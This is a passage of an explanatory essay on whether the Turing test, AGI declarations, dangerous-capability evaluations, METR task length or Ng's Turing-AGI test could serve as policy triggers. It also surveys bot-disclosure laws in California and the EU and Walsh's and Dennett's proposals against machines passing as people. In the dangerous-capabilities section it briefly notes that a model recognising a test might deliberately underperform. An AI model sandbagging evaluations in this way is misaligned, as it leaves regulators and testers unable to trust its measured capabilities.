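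Their claim about slow effects also holds better in some fields than in others. A factory has to buy machines and retrain staff before AI changes its output. A mathematical proof needs neither, and AI changed mathematics within months in 2026. Software attacks can spread just as quickly. The disagreement also matters for export controls, which arguments like Hammond's treat as a way to gain time. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a lead of a few months matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive.

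They make an exception for AI that rapidly improves itself. Because it could have sudden effects, they want early warning systems for it, which would in effect be policy triggers. They also point out that definitions of AGI don't cover this kind of self-improvement. Their essay is most persuasive as a case against one general threshold, and it allows for narrow ones in fields where harm could come quickly.

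### Whether human likeness is the wrong yardstick

In August 2026, José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues published "The next Turing tests" in *Science*. They argue that researchers long ago stopped using the Turing test as a formal benchmark but still think of progress as movement towards human level and beyond. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from Cambridge's Center for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), lists the three standpoints Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues would use instead: diversity, partnership and systemicity.

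Diversity means asking whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. A hospital that wants help reading scans at night needs a system that reliably flags what it is unsure about, but the system doesn't need to tell jokes. A school that wants a reading tutor needs one that is patient and understands what confuses a seven-year-old. Ranking systems on a single scale from subhuman to superhuman wouldn't help the hospital or the school choose.

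At a 2025 Cambridge conference on the subject, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, one of the article's co-authors, gave a reason to expect uneven abilities. *From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, reports him as saying that models do better with the kinds of tasks and the answers that were common in their training data. Testers can check for this with pairs of tasks that differ only in how common they are, such as decoding a well-known cipher and an equally simple but rare one.

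Partnership is about how a system affects the people who use it. Suppose a programmer works twice as fast with an AI assistant but after a year can no longer find errors without it. Someone would have to test the programmer alone to detect this loss, because testing the assistant alone or the two together would not reveal it.

Systemicity concerns the effects on everyone else. A program that writes excellent job applications helps the first person who uses it. If every applicant uses it, employers receive thousands of polished letters that don't help them choose between applicants, and applicants with personal connections may gain at the expense of the rest.

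Hernández-Orallo argued earlier, in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, that machines should replace humans as both the standard for intelligence and its judges. The 2026 article also drops the human standard, but it centers on the effects on people.

These standpoints suit a regulator deciding whether to approve a particular use, but they are much less suited to deciding when to act, because none of them sets a clear threshold. "Beneficial to society overall" is also a political judgement, and two honest evaluators could easily disagree about it. Comparing AI with people is sometimes appropriate. A government that wants to know how many jobs AI could take over has to ask whether AI can do the work as well as the people now doing it.

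### Who gets to declare a pass

A policy trigger has to give the same result for people who want different outcomes, and the Turing test doesn't. Rao reported that AI had passed, while the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* states that no reported test has met the conditions Turing specified, which would make every claimed pass irrelevant. Both views are defensible. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) compared a simple version of the test with a stricter one that used two chat windows, and found that AI could easily deceive people in the simple version.

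If a licensing law depended on the result of a Turing test, a developer who wanted to avoid a licence could honestly report a failure by testing GPT-4.5 without a persona prompt, and a campaigner could just as honestly report a clear pass by adding one. A statute could fix the prompt, the judges, the time and the pass mark, but legislators would then argue over those details, knowing which choices favoured which side.

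OpenAI and Microsoft have already tried using an AI milestone as a contractual trigger. Under their original agreement, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's later technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. According to *Why there is no AGI*, a newsletter post by natlikethat, the companies replaced this clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. Nobody can dispute whether a fixed date has arrived, but it doesn't depend on what AI can do by then.

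### Machines that pass as people

For impersonation, the objection that the test measures only human likeness no longer applies, since the likeness is what does the harm.

Machines could not yet pass as human well when *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) proposed a law against it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, took the name from Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of a motor vehicle with a red flag. Under his law, designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. The identification rule also covers machines dealing with other machines. For example, a bot sent to negotiate for a car should know whether the dealer is a person.

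Walsh discussed four areas where the law might apply:

- **Self-driving cars** could carry special plates or a magenta flashing light, so that other drivers know what to expect from them.
- **Virtual assistants** would have to answer plainly. When Walsh asked Apple's Siri whether it was a computer, it would neither confirm nor deny it.
- **Online poker** players could find out whether an opponent was a program that never tires and calculates odds exactly.
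- **Computer-written text** was the hardest case. Walsh thought readers might not mind an unlabelled table of share prices but might want a label on a match report.

Walsh accepted that some exceptions would be worth debating, since a robot that seemed human might be a better companion for an elderly person. He also admitted that the 1865 law had restricted cars more than safety required, which benefited the railways. Parliament dropped the red flag in 1896. Walsh thought a society used to AI might repeal his law too, but he argued that people need the most warning when a technology is new. To critics who said it was too early, he replied that people credit machines with abilities they don't have, so people will be fooled long before machines can really act like humans.

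Daniel Dennett, who had defended the Turing test in 1984, made a moral case for similar rules in a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*. He called machines that pass for human "counterfeit people" and compared them with counterfeit money, which harms more than the person who accepts it because it makes everyone less willing to trust money. He thought people who can't tell whether they are talking to a person would likewise stop trusting conversation, on which democracy depends. He wanted governments to outlaw making counterfeit people and passing them on, and to require hidden marks in AI output like those that stop photocopiers from copying banknotes.

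Bergen described a more everyday version of the worry in UC San Diego's account of his experiments with Jones. He said many people would like to use bots to get others to reveal their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product.

California had already passed a bot law covering votes and sales. *No Bots About It* (Anscombe, Sheridan and Brooks, 2018) describes that law as partly a response to election interference on Twitter. The state has since passed a wider law for customer service, and the EU has a rule for chatbots in general.

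| Law | Applies from | Who it covers | When they must disclose | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (2018) | 1 July 2019 | Anyone using a bot online to make a sale or influence a vote | If they mean to mislead people about the bot's identity | $2,500 per violation |
| California's AB 1609 (2026) | 1 January 2027 | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue, for customer service chatbots | If the chatbot would probably mislead a reasonable person | $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation |
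| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Unless it is obvious that the system is AI | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The California Legislature's 2018 law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is narrow. A prosecutor has to show that someone meant to mislead people about a bot's identity in order to deceive them about what it was saying. The law wouldn't cover a bot that only kept a lonely person company. Individuals can't sue under it, as Perkins Coie (2019) noted, so enforcement depends largely on the state's attorney general.

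A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have required most of what Walsh proposes. BillTrack50's *CA AB410* (2025) summarises it as requiring bots to disclose what they are at first contact and to answer truthfully when asked. It passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee held it that August and it did not become law.

AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, drops the need to prove intent. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), large businesses may not present a customer service chatbot as human. They must also give a clear notice whenever a reasonable person would probably be misled, a standard California already applied to companion chatbots. Customers can ask for a human, and the business must try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment within one business day.

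The "reasonable person" standard is close to a Turing test, but Jones and Bergen's judges were looking for a machine, whereas a customer with a billing problem is thinking about the bill. A chatbot that loses most laboratory games could therefore still mislead many customers, and a court that used the laboratory pass mark would not protect them.

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the July amendments did not delay Article 50's transparency duty for chatbots, which applies from 2 August whatever a system's risk category. Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* (2026) gives the exception for cases where the circumstances make it obvious that the system is AI. The exception is harder to rely on when a chatbot seems more human, so the duty applies in more cases as the technology improves, without anyone having to announce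 a threshold.

The amendments did delay one related duty. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark their output in a form that other software can detect, much as Dennett wanted. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

All of these laws regulate what companies and individuals do, so they could take effect without anyone deciding whether a machine had passed the Turing test. They will work best on businesses that want to obey the law. A swindler running a downloaded model abroad won't add a notice, and a notice doesn't make a machine less persuasive. Walsh also foresaw that a disclosure law would make Turing tests harder to run, and expected researchers to switch to tests of explicit skills.

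### Other things to measure

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the Turing test. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes the Marcus test, in which a machine must explain the plot, humour and sarcasm of a video, and the Lovelace test, which requires original ideas that go beyond the machine's training data. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* adds the "coffee test", in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Another used sentences like Winograd's, which language models now resolve easily. If a legislature had written that test into a statute, the law would already have been triggered, though passing the test shows little about how dangerous a model is.

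Bengio no longer treats the Turing test as the critical threshold. By February 2026, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he thought even AGI was a poor marker because AI's abilities are uneven, so a system can be dangerous in one respect while weak in others. He wanted careful scientific evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

An evaluation of dangerous capabilities might measure whether a model can break into a well-defended network or guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The result bears directly on the harm a government wants to prevent. But as with the Turing test, the score can depend on how the model is set up. If a persona prompt can double a model's score at seeming human, then better instructions or tools might also greatly improve its score at hacking. A developer who tests carelessly will report that the model is safer than it is, and a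 model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform.

METR's measure of task length is more general. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Because the measure has risen fairly steadily, it also gives some advance notice. A 40-hour working week is 4.1 doublings beyond what GPT-5 managed in August 2025, so at the pace Hammond cited, models would reach it between December 2026 and January 2028.

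The result depends on the tasks and success rate METR chose. A model that succeeds at only half of the tasks that take a person a week isn't ready to do them unsupervised, and performance on software tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to performance in nursing or diplomacy.

In January 2026, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, proposed a broader test of work called the Turing-AGI test (Ng, 2026, *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026*). A judge gives the candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, a computer with internet access and ordinary software, and designs several days of work for it. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls with ongoing feedback. A machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

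Ng keeps what he considers the best feature of Turing's design, a judge who can ask for anything. Developers can tune a model to a published benchmark, even unintentionally, but they can't prepare for a job they haven't seen. He drops the requirement to deceive the judge, since the Loebner contests had rewarded programs for imitating typing errors. He mainly wants to temper expectations. He thinks companies justify talk of imminent AGI by lowering the standard, and that it would be "a good thing" if every system failed his test.

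However, passing once would show only that a machine could do one job, and Ng doesn't say how many jobs would amount to general intelligence. The judge's choice of task could decide the result, just as the choice of judge can in the Turing test.

| Possible trigger | What it measures | Who decides | How people could game it | What it could reasonably start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | How well a machine passes for a person in conversation | Judges, under rules someone else writes | Choose the persona, the judges or the time limit | A review of fraud and disclosure rules |
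| Declaration of AGI | Whatever the company's definition covers | Usually the company | Lower or raise the definition | Questions to the company |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Ability to do a specific kind of harm | Government or independent testers, with access to the model | Test with weak instructions or tools | Stronger security, or limits on release |
| Task length | Length of task a model completes half the time | The testing group | Choose tasks that suit or don't suit the model | Closer monitoring and planning for effects on jobs |
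| Turing-AGI test | Ability to learn and do a skilled job over several days | A judge who designs the work | Choose an unusually easy or hard job | Help for workers in the occupations tested |
| Diversity, partnership and systemicity | Fit for a role, and effects on users and society | Regulators, with the people affected | Study effects too briefly or too narrowly | Approval or withdrawal of a particular use |

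A policy triggered by a less reliable measure should do less harm if the result is wrong. If a doubtful Turing test result led a consumer agency to review its fraud rules, a mistake would waste a few months of staff time. A rule that halted AI development on the same result could cost billions of dollars if the result were wrong, and it would give companies a strong incentive to make their systems fail the test.

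A measure that rises steadily has a further advantage, because a government can set the trigger below the level it fears and use the interval to prepare:

trigger level = feared level / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)

Suppose officials decided that AI able to complete 40-hour tasks called for new safeguards, which would take a year to put in place. If task length doubled every seven months, they would have to start when models could complete tasks of about 12 hours. If it doubled every four months, they would have to start at 5 hours. Success rates in Turing tests also rise gradually, but nobody has linked any particular rate to a danger other than impersonation.
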